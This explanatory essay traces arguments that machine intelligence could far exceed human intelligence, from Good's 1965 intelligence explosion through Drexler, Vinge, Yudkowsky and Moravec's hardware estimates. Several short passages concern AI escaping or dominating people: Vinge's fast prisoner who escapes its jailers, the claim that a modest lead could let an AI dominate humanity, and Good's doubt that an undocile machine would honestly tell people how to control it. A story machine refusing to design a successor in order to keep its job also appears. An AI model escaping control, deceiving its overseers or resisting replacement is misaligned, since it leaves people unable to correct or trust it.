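# The Claim That Human Intelligence Is Far from the Maximum, and Its Role in Early Superintelligence Arguments

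## What it means to say human intelligence is far from the maximum

From the 1960s to the 2010s, several writers on artificial intelligence argued that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible, and that machines could go far beyond it. Arithmetic is the clearest example. A careful person with pencil and paper needs several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers and may make a mistake, while a calculator shows the product at once. Even the fastest person is clearly not at the limit of how fast multiplication can be done. The writers held that the same is true of thinking in general, including science, engineering and planning. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book on the subject, calls the human level "a minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

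A superintelligence is an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good called it an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Words like "higher" and "highest" assume a scale that people and machines share. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the researcher Kaj Sotala uses one from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Readers who distrust any single scale can follow the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), and substitute a particular ability, such as skill at programming, and much of the argument still holds.

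### Which maximum?

The phrase "far from the maximum" says little until somebody says which maximum. There are at least three candidates.

The lowest ceiling is that of human brains. On any task, human performance ranges from the beginner's to the best performer's, and the top of that range is the human ceiling. The headroom is the distance between that ceiling and the best possible performance.

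The next ceiling is that of any biological brain. A brain made of neurons could perhaps be better than every human brain, but improvements involve trade-offs. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the available energy, according to *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing*. Signals also take longer to cross large brains. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that they take over a hundred times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker nerve fibres would carry signals faster, but fewer of them fit into the same space, according to *Biology, geometry and information*.

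*Evolution of the human brain* describes a scaling model by Hofman that estimates the biological limit on a primate brain's processing power. As the brain grows in this model, the cortex and its wiring eventually crowd out everything else. Processing power peaks at a volume of about 3,600 cubic centimetres, between two and three times the size of a human brain today. Modern humans already have about two-thirds of that peak processing power, so if the model is right, a brain of the same general design could have at most about 50% more than ours.

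The limit set by physics is much higher. It is whatever the best arrangement of matter and energy could do, whether or not anyone could ever build it. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates that an imaginary one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The fastest supercomputers of the mid-2020s fill whole halls and perform roughly 10^18, which is more than thirty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) fewer. Operations are not the same thing as intelligence, though, and nobody knows how much thinking the extra operations would make possible.

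The same biological evidence can support opposite conclusions, depending on which ceiling the reader has in mind. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* suggests that adding neurons to the brain, or speeding up communication between them, would soon run into limits of noise and energy. These limits can seem to count against superintelligence, but writers on superintelligence take them as support, because if neurons are the bottleneck, a machine made of something else avoids it. Chalmers reasons this way about brain enhancement, which he expects to be at best a first stage, since any system with a biological core keeps the speed limits of biology and perhaps the limits of brain architecture.

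The argument does not require intelligence to be unlimited. A finite limit far above the human level would support it equally well. Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium lists "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" among the unsupported assumptions behind forecasts of superhuman AI, and perhaps some forecasters do assume it.

### Four claims that travel together

Even with the ceiling fixed, the historical texts often merge four claims that need separate support.

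1. Possibility: a system more intelligent than the best human could exist.
2. Headroom: the distance between the best human and the best possible system is large.
3. Crossing: machines that reach the human level would cover much of that distance soon afterwards.
4. Power: a system that had covered it would have great power over the world.

Weather forecasting, which Sotala uses to discuss the limits of prediction, shows how the possibility claim can be true without the headroom claim. Suppose the best human forecaster is reliable for five days ahead. A machine reliable for six days would establish the possibility claim. But small errors in the starting measurements grow as a forecast runs on. If they make every forecast unreliable after day seven, the headroom is only two days and the headroom claim is false.

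If the limit is instead day sixty, the headroom is large. But if each extra day of reliable forecasting takes a year of building new weather stations and satellites, even a brilliant machine needs half a century to get there, and the crossing claim fails. If the machine reaches day sixty within a month of matching the human, it can predict where a hurricane will land, but it still cannot stop the hurricane, and its forecast changes nothing if nobody acts on it. In that case the power claim fails while the other three hold.

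Sotala adds a caution for critics. That prediction has limits does not show that humans are anywhere near them.

Whether the headroom above human intelligence is "large" also depends on the scale. Chalmers observes that if an argument for rapid growth succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. For example, a thousandfold gap on an ordinary scale is a gap of three units on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The headroom claim is therefore interesting only on a measure that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Chalmers specifies the gap by comparison, defining a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

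Objections usually challenge just one of the four claims. Chalmers lists several such obstacles. People might already be near an upper limit of intelligence, which would remove the headroom. There might be headroom, but people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves. Each improvement might make the next one smaller, say 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, until the crossing stalls. Or machines might improve enormously at one thing, such as programming, without getting better at the things that give power, such as waging war or making peace.

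In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the crossing claim. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that the explosive growth others predict will happen, though he does not call it physically impossible. Arithmetic from his paper shows that the time needed to cover the same headroom depends heavily on the growth rate. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. At 2% a year, the same rise would take almost 350 years.

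The power claim can also hold if the headroom is small. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that groups of humans have often come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains did not differ significantly from those of the people they conquered. On this view, a modest lead over humans might be enough for an AI to dominate them.

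### Faster, better, or more of them

"More intelligent" can also mean several things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares them to the ways a baker can improve: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Bostrom calls the corresponding forms speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A faster mind does what a human mind does in less time. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gives the example of a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely find a way out, given years of its own time. Vinge calls this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity" and thinks speed alone leaves something out. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce a single human insight in a thousand years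 of dog life.

A dog falls short of a human in the quality of its thinking. Sotala, following Bostrom, points to animals that lack human abilities even after intensive training. They get the same chances to observe and learn but cannot make the same use of them. We can say that one mind is ten times faster than another, but there is no obvious way to say that it is ten times better in this sense.

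Adding people helps with some work and hardly at all with other work. One person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one of them alone. The ten people would, however, have the advantage of different knowledge and approaches.

Current descriptions of advanced AI tend to combine all of this. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and running as millions of copies. He adds that the response time of the physical world may hold such a system back. For example, a system that thinks faster must still wait a week for a cell culture that takes a week to grow.

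### Neurons and transistors

Many of the arguments rest on a comparison between brain cells and computer parts, so some basic facts are useful.

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along a fibre called the axon to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron makes another more or less likely to spike. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, and its conduction speed is how fast a spike moves along the axon.

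A transistor is an electrical switch that is either on or off. A modern chip has billions of them, and a regular clock signal synchronizes their switching. The clock rate is the number of ticks per second, and one gigahertz is a billion ticks per second.

Bostrom's book compares the two in a passage that appears online as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. In round figures:

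| | Human brain | Computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of state per second | up to about 200 | about 2 billion |
| Speed of signals | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Number of parts | a little under 100 billion neurons | no fixed limit short of physics |

The top row gives a ratio of ten million for component speed, meaning how often a single part can change state. How fast a whole system thinks also depends on how its parts share the work.

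Throughput is the amount of work a system finishes in a given time when many steps run at once, while serial speed is how quickly it gets through steps that must wait for one another. Ten people can search a field about ten times as fast as one because nobody has to wait for anyone else, but nine extra people are close to useless in a treasure hunt where each clue gives the place of the next. Most jobs mix parallel and serial work, and the serial part limits how much extra helpers can speed up the whole. If a tenth of a job has to happen in strict sequence, no number of helpers can make the whole job more than ten times faster.

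Brains have high throughput but low serial speed. Bostrom estimates that anything a person does in under a second, such as recognising a face, cannot involve much more than a hundred sequential steps. The brain can do this in so few steps because vast numbers of neurons work in parallel. A chip can perform millions of sequential steps in a second.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses a deliberately cautious example to convert component speed into thinking speed. Suppose a machine needs a thousand transistor switches, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. At a billion switches a second, it could do the work of a million spikes in sequence each second, while a fast neuron manages about a hundred. The machine could therefore think 10,000 times faster than a person. The supplement presents this as an illustration of what is physically possible, not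 as an estimate of what fully simulating a neuron would take.

Signal speed limits how large a brain or machine can be and still work as a single unit. If a signal has to make a round trip within a hundredth of a second, it can reach parts up to 60 centimetres away at 120 metres a second, or up to 1,500 kilometres away at the speed of light. A machine could therefore be far larger than a brain without longer delays between its parts.

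### The premises behind the claim

Arguments that there is a lot of room above human intelligence draw on three kinds of premise, and *Plenty of Room Above Us* uses all three in one sentence. It calls human ability "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker created by evolution", citing how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can pass through a primate's birth canal.

Writers use the speed of neurons to argue that human thinking could run much faster on other hardware. They also argue that, because the skull and the body's energy supply limit brain size, a machine could have far more working parts than any brain. Their third argument, evolutionary contingency, is that humans are merely the first species to become clever enough for a technological civilisation, so the human level is not a natural stopping point.

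## I. J. Good and the 1960s: why machines would not stop at the human level

The claim predates most of the evidence that writers now offer for it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip us. His reasons, which had little to do with hardware, were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

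The mathematician John von Neumann compared the components of brains and computers in lectures he left unfinished at his death in 1957, which were published the following year. He reckoned that a neuron needs roughly a hundredth of a second to fire and recover, while the vacuum tubes and transistors of the time needed a millionth to a ten-millionth of a second. Electronic components were therefore ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster, but neurons were smaller and gave off less heat, by a factor of a hundred million to a billion. Dividing one advantage by the other, von Neumann found that a given volume of brain could perform about ten thousand times as many elementary actions per second as the same volume of electronics. He warned that this figure is only rough, because some steps must wait for the results of others. He concluded that efficient brains will tend to do many things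 at once, while efficient computers will tend to do fewer things, faster.

I. J. Good and Turing talked about machine intelligence while they were breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, as Good told the statistician David Banks in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996). He said two things provoked him to write about it at length: a book on the brain by the psychologist Donald Hebb, and the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that IBM had asked him to evaluate. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the lecture that came out of that evaluation, already contains the main idea that once somebody has built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it can design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow.

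### The explosion argument

Most of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is about how a brain might store and recall meanings, and the passage that made it famous takes up a few lines near the start. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would "far surpass" any human at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would therefore be better than us at designing machines and could produce ones better than itself. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave us far behind.

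Suppose that the best human engineers build machine A, and that A is a better engineer than any of them. Then A ought to be able to build a machine B that is better than the best they could build, and therefore better than A. This is sound enough as long as A is not already the best machine possible, so the argument assumes some room for improvement and cannot establish it. An explosion also requires B to build a C that is better by a worthwhile margin, and C to do the same with a D, and Good gives no reason to expect the margins to stay worthwhile.

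Good's definition also compares the machine with individual people, but no single engineer designs a modern computer. A machine could be a better designer than any engineer in the industry and still be worse than the industry as a whole. Good could fairly answer that people would build more than one machine, or that "far surpass" is meant to cover the difference, but much of his argument would then rest on the definition.

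Good considered one objection, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, because such a machine could improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

The most important omission concerns the step before the intelligence explosion. The explosion starts from a machine already far more intelligent than humans, so the argument also needs to explain how a machine that merely equals humans would become one. Good explains this step in a single sentence.

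### Double the cost

In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that building a machine merely as intelligent as a man would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

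Good does not derive that figure where he states it or return to it in his conclusions, but his own prices allow a rough check. He guesses that a hundred billion dollars might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, which makes ten billion neurons. Two hundred billion dollars would buy twenty billion, enough for two ordinary brains or one brain of twice the size. Two ordinary minds are not an ultraintelligence, and a single mind of double size would be one only if ability rose very steeply with the number of neurons just above the human level.

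Good's earlier lecture suggests that he may have believed something like this. In it he says that no mechanical brain will be really useful until it is near a "critical size", so the world will go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He also says that a chimpanzee has almost as many neurons in its cortex (the brain's outer layer) as a human has. If so small a difference in the number of neurons separates chimpanzees from humans, doubling the number might greatly increase intelligence.

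Good does not draw that inference. He mentions the chimpanzee while arguing that artificial brains will be hard to build. The comparison also gives a reason to doubt the inference. If chimpanzees have nearly as many neurons as we do, they mostly lack something else, and spending the second hundred billion on more neurons may not be the way to get more intelligence.

So the figure is a guess, but a weaker point doesn't depend on it and is a fair reply to Bowden. It would be an odd coincidence if more money stopped buying improvements at exactly the amount needed to build a human-level machine. This gives some support to the claim that machines could surpass human intelligence, but very little evidence of how far they could surpass it, or how much of that improvement spending the same amount again would buy.

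### A million times faster, and still too slow

Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, which would give them a speed advantage over the brain of "say a million". He does not show the calculation, but in the 1959 lecture he says that a neuron cannot fire again for about a millisecond. That allows at most a thousand spikes a second, and a billion divided by a thousand is a million. With von Neumann's slower neuron, the same computer would be ten million times as fast.

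Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with an enormous number of parts working at the same time, because the brain is parallel to a degree "out of all proportion" to any computer then in existence. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses.

Good leaves the arithmetic behind this to the reader. A computer with one very fast processor could imitate the cortex by attending to each neuron in turn. The processor gets through a million pulses in the time a neuron needs for one spike. Even if one pulse were enough to do a neuron's work, the processor would cover only a million of the five billion neurons in that time, so it would run 5,000 times slower than the cortex. If it needed a pulse for each synapse, and each neuron has a thousand synapses, it would run five million times slower,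 even though its components are much faster than neurons.

Good therefore guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could compete with the brain at recall. In 1962 he had speculated that by 1978 a million units might be enough to model the cortex, according to the IEEE Computer Society's profile *Irving John (Jack) Good*. To avoid so much wiring, he suggested that each artificial neuron might carry a tiny short-range radio. The more exactly two neurons were tuned to each other, the stronger their connection would be.

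Good was not certain that the machine needed so many parts. Neurons are unreliable, and some die during a person's lifetime, yet the brain works very well. He inferred that the brain must depend partly on redundancy, duplication that keeps a system working when some of its parts fail. A machine made of reliable parts could leave out much of that duplication, so it might need far fewer operations per second than the brain performs.

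Suppose the brain uses a hundred neurons to do reliably what one perfect component could do. The machine then has to match the work of fifty million neurons instead of five billion. At one pulse per neuron, the single fast processor would be only fifty times too slow. Good gives no figure of his own and says only that it is "just possible" that a conventional design would be enough. He also dislikes the waste in a machine that leaves most of its components idle at any moment.

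This is the most careful part of the paper. Good did not treat the ratio of component speeds as a ratio of intelligence, or assume that a machine would need as many operations as the brain performs.

### Whales and statements

Good noticed that counting neurons has its own problems. Among his figures for the cortex, he cites an estimate that whales have roughly three times as many neurons as humans, and adds, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" The exclamation mark suggests that he was not firmly committed to the idea.

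Still, the aside about whales fits poorly with the claim that a machine at double the cost would be ultraintelligent. At ten dollars a neuron, a whale's brain would cost three hundred billion dollars, 50% more than that machine, yet whales do not seem to be ultraintelligent. Perhaps whales use their neurons for other things, or the estimate was wrong (modern counts have revised both the whale and the human figures). But if the estimate was right, the number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence, and doubling it is not a reliable way to achieve ultraintelligence.

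Good also wrote that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. He does not say how he got the number, but it looks generous, since reaching it would mean learning nearly four hundred new statements every day for seventy years. Computers could already store ten million statements without great difficulty.

Good did not think this made the machine superior, because what impressed him about human memory was recall, the ability to find the right item among millions from a slight clue. He thought a machine would probably have to be ultraparallel to do the same. By the mid-1960s, machines could already match or exceed the human limit on one ingredient of intelligence, but no intelligence explosion followed, so surpassing humans in a single ability does not necessarily lead to broader gains.

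Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, as a child does, and would handle ordinary language with great facility. This broadly describes the language models of the 2020s. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

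### Docile enough to tell us

Good wanted people to build the machine soon. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He gives this claim little direct support. He says the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might solve both the problems that "microbes and men" had created and the social problems it would create itself.

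One writer had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than a hundred billion pounds. Half in jest, Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. But he noted that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might also make the human race redundant.

Good returned to this uncertainty in the paper's best-known sentence, writing that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that people who quote the sentence almost always leave out this condition.

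Good's condition is strange because it relies on the machine to teach people how to control it. A machine that gives honest and correct instructions for its own control is already largely under control. If the machine is not docile, it has no obvious reason to give them.

Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile does not limit the intelligence explosion. He attaches the condition to the benefit that people could stop inventing things. His reasoning about machines that design better machines holds even if the first one is not docile.

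Good's earlier lecture had put more of the responsibility on people. He said the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He also favoured research on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers, because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

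Vinge's later objection that Good did not pursue the danger holds for the 1965 paper, but in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) Good suggested that somebody should start an association to deal with it.

Late in life Good seems to have changed his mind about the opening sentence. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes from it. In it, Good recalls the line about survival, explains that he wrote it during the Cold War, and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He called us lemmings and thought that international competition means we cannot prevent the machines from taking over.

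The society's published profile confirms the award but does not include these remarks, so the source for them is Barrat's quotation from a private document. Barrat shares the pessimism he reports, but he explains how he got the document and quotes the passage directly, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. In that passage Good still takes for granted that machines will surpass us, and he expects rivalry between countries to keep anyone from stopping them.

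## Neuron speed and brain-scale hardware, 1976 to 2005

Good guessed at many of his figures, and he was writing about a machine that nobody could build. From the mid-1970s, other writers had more data on the brain, and computers were growing more powerful every year. These writers compared the speed of nerve tissue with that of electronics and concluded that a brain-like machine could think about a million times faster than a person. They also estimated how many operations a second a brain performs, and used this to work out when a computer would perform as many. Both calculations suggested that hardware would pass the human level without slowing down.

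### An engineer's year in ten seconds

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things atom by atom. He also asked how fast technology would advance once AI systems could use them for engineering.

Drexler estimated that a brain-like device made of electronics would run about a million times faster than a brain. He compared both switching speeds and signal speeds. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches already responded about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres a second, and electrical signals travel about a million times faster. Drexler used the smaller ratio because a switch can't respond until a signal reaches it.

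Drexler's design gives every synapse its own switch, so it avoids Good's difficulty that one fast processor would have to handle billions of neurons in turn. But it requires building and wiring up hundreds of trillions of switches, which is why Drexler needed assemblers. He admitted that comparing a synapse to a switch was crude, since a synapse also changes its structure as the brain learns.

Drexler thought that shorter wires could raise the advantage above ten million, and that only cooling might prevent this. He therefore described a cautious design the size of a coffee mug, which runs a million times faster than a brain and gives off a million times as much heat. If a brain runs on 15 watts, the mug needs 15 megawatts. In Drexler's design, about three tons of water flow through it each minute. That much power would warm the water by 70 to 80 degrees Celsius, so cool water would come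 out close to boiling, as he says.

He also says that the machine does an engineer's year of work every ten seconds. In ten seconds it does ten million seconds of thinking, or about 2,800 hours. That is 347 eight-hour days, so the claim is right for an engineer who works nearly every day of the year. In an hour the machine would do about 360 years of work. Each year of work would use about 42 kilowatt-hours, or a few dollars' worth of electricity.

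Fifteen megawatts would also power a million human brains, and a million engineers thinking for ten seconds would put in the same number of hours as the machine. The machine's only advantage over them is serial speed, which lets it complete a design that they could not, one in which each step depends on the one before.

One objection is that a fast designer must still test its designs. Drexler replied that the equipment would be small and fast too. He argued that apparatus on the scale of a living cell would take only minutes to build, and that a million ordinary experiments could run at once. But a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a ten-minute wait as 19 years. Running experiments side by side does not help when each one depends on the result of the last, and a million five-year drug trials run at once still take five years. So the millionfold figure applies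 to thinking, and technology as a whole would speed up by less.

Drexler expected the advance to end eventually, with many fields quickly reaching the limits set by natural law and then halting on "a lofty plateau of achievement". His argument, like the headroom claim, requires only that the limits be very high.

### What a fast dog can't do

The prisoner in Vinge's example, which he used to dispute Drexler's view that people could confine such machines, also thinks a million times faster than the jailers. But the prisoner is only weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity, as Vinge called it, would require a better mind as well as a faster one, though he found it hard to say precisely what that would be like. His example of the sped-up dog shows why speed alone would not be enough.

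At a million times normal speed, the dog would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours, but if a dog can't have a human insight at all, it still wouldn't have one by the end. Similarly, some ideas may be as far beyond human minds as algebra is beyond a dog's, and a faster human mind would not reach them either. Speed alone shows that a machine could do sooner what people could do eventually, but not that better thinking than ours is possible, or how much better it could be.

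The dog analogy may be a little unfair to fast humans. Unlike dogs, people write things down and build on earlier results, and a thousand years of human effort has produced ideas that nobody had at the start. But those ideas came from many people, and Vinge thought a single fast mind would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. Elsewhere he says that any mind whose capacity stayed the same would start to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which would pass in a day or two at a million times human speed.

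The speed argument also requires a human-level mind to speed up, and nobody had written a program at that level. In a 1998 collection, *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Bostrom suggests that if the software proves very hard to write, the first weak superintelligences might be "uploads", human brains copied into a computer. If uploading is impossible, superintelligence has to wait until someone writes the software.

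Vinge also expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts, so he inferred that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If he was right, the first human-level program would have computing power to spare, and its owners could speed it up almost at once. Slow progress on software would therefore make the eventual move past human level faster.

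Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In an annotated reprint, he wrote that the range still seemed reasonable to him in 2003.

### Two years, one year, six months

Speed matters more if the fast minds are designing the next computers. In *Sites* (1996), a mailing list message, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Its opening, which a blogger quotes in *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, observes that computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose that AIs reach human equivalence and take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' work in one year. Their speed then doubles again, and the same amount of work takes six months, then three months, then six weeks.

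The total time is a geometric series:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) years have passed. The tenth doubling makes the researchers about a thousand times faster and comes a day and a half before the four years are up. The twentieth brings them to Drexler's figure of a million times and comes two minutes before the end. The infinitely many remaining doublings have to happen in those two minutes.

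No physical machine can do that, but the argument would still matter if only the first ten doublings happened. Those ten depend on the assumption that every doubling takes two years of the researchers' own experience. This means that later doublings are no harder than earlier ones and that no part of the work has to wait for anything slower than the researchers.

Robin Hanson (1996) objected to this on the same mailing list. He said that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

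Hanson did not develop his second objection, but it could change the total time. Suppose each doubling needs *r* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *r*/2 times as long as the last, and if *r* is below 2, all the doublings together take 2/(1 − *r*/2) years. That is Yudkowsky's four years if *r* is 1, and eight years if *r* is 1.5. If *r* is 2, the extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty, so each doubling takes two years, as it did before the AIs took over the research.

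Or suppose that research does not get harder, but that each round, initially two years long, includes six months of building a factory, which faster thinking cannot shorten. Ten doublings then take about eight years instead of four, and the pace settles at about one doubling every six months, which is very fast but never infinite. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, makes the general point in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". By a resistive term he means that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support will interrupt the process.

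Some evidence already suggested that *r* was above 1. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, reports that a new chip took about 400 engineers to produce, that the industry spent $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research and development, and that these figures had grown over the years. If each doubling needs more engineers than the last, it probably needs more thinking too, though Bostrom doesn't say how much more.

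Leitl (1996), another member of the mailing list, denied that computer power was still doubling every two years. He thought it had already reached "the saturation zone", partly because the rate at which processors could get data from memory was hardly rising. He turned out to be wrong. By Bostrom's figures, the fastest supercomputer went from 1.5 trillion operations a second in December 1997 to 260 trillion in October 2005, doubling about once a year. But much of the gain came from using more processors at once. Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene would get its power from massive parallelism rather than from dramatically faster processors. The trend was increasing throughput much more than serial speed, but Yudkowsky's series depends on researchers thinking faster.

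Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete, but he returned to the question in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, would speed up if somebody gave Intel's engineers sealed computers from 2018. He said he could not answer because he did not work at Intel, but he thought engineers limited to computers from 1998 would not fall all the way back to the 1998 rate of improvement. If so, the speed of progress does not simply follow the speed of the computers. This is only indirect evidence about the series, because Intel's engineers would think at human speed in either case.

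### Enough power to fly

The version of Yudkowsky's essay that the blogger quotes gives 2021 as the year when computers match the brain. Any such date depends on an estimate of the brain's processing power, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had been making these estimates for twenty years.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that AI progress was disappointing because its computers were about a million times too weak. He compared AI to flight, writing that "with enough power anything will fly" and that early aircraft had failed for lack of power, even though birds had shown that flight was possible.

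Moravec first considered vision. He assumed that the eye delivers ten images a second, each with a million points, and estimated that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations to each point, or ten billion operations a second. A PDP-10, a typical computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million points, or about 6,000 operations a second. By this estimate, the visual system was 1.6 million times faster. Moravec then divided this figure by ten because a flexible computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. A separate estimate, based on 40 billion neurons that can each change state a thousand times a second, also put the gap at about a million.

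Moravec thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. A thousand dollars would buy a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. By 1986, a million dollars would buy the power of a million such machines.

Moravec also compared the brain's energy use with the thermodynamic minimum for each bit of information a system generates. He calculated that the brain used about a hundred million times that minimum, while the PDP-10 used about a billion billion times as much as the minimum. By this measure, the brain was far from the physical limit of efficiency, but in 1976 it was still about ten billion times more efficient than the PDP-10.

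John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, doubted the conclusion in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and that existing computers might reach it with good enough programs. But he granted that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase.

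McCarthy's best objection uses Moravec's own figures. If one operation on a million-point picture takes 160 seconds, a thousand operations take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he lacked only computing power, he should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person, only very slowly.

Moravec's essay partly answers this. More computing power would let researchers test competing methods and learn from the results, which is hard when each trial takes two days. This is a good reason to want faster computers, but it implies that nobody yet knew which program to run. In a later article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he complained that researchers had played down the shortage of computing power, partly because they feared for their funding.

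### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gives a simpler derivation. It starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did similar work.

The retina sends signals down about a million fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small part of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina's work is therefore worth:

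1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10^14.

The last step is the weakest. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A retina covering a full square centimetre at that thickness would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times as large. To get his factor of 100,000, the retina must have about a third of that volume, which is consistent with his description.

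Volume may also be the wrong thing to compare. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only a thousand times as many. Scaling by neurons instead of volume gives 10^12 operations a second, which is a hundredth of his answer and about the same as a million PDP-10s. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain does as much useful work for its size as the retina.

Moravec's estimate allows each neuron only a thousand instructions a second. He agrees that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce a thousand precisely timed pulses in that second. He has in mind very efficient programs that would imitate groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

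Moravec uses chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, but nobody had measured that efficiency. If it were one in three thousand, the same match would support an estimate of 10^16 instructions a second for the brain.

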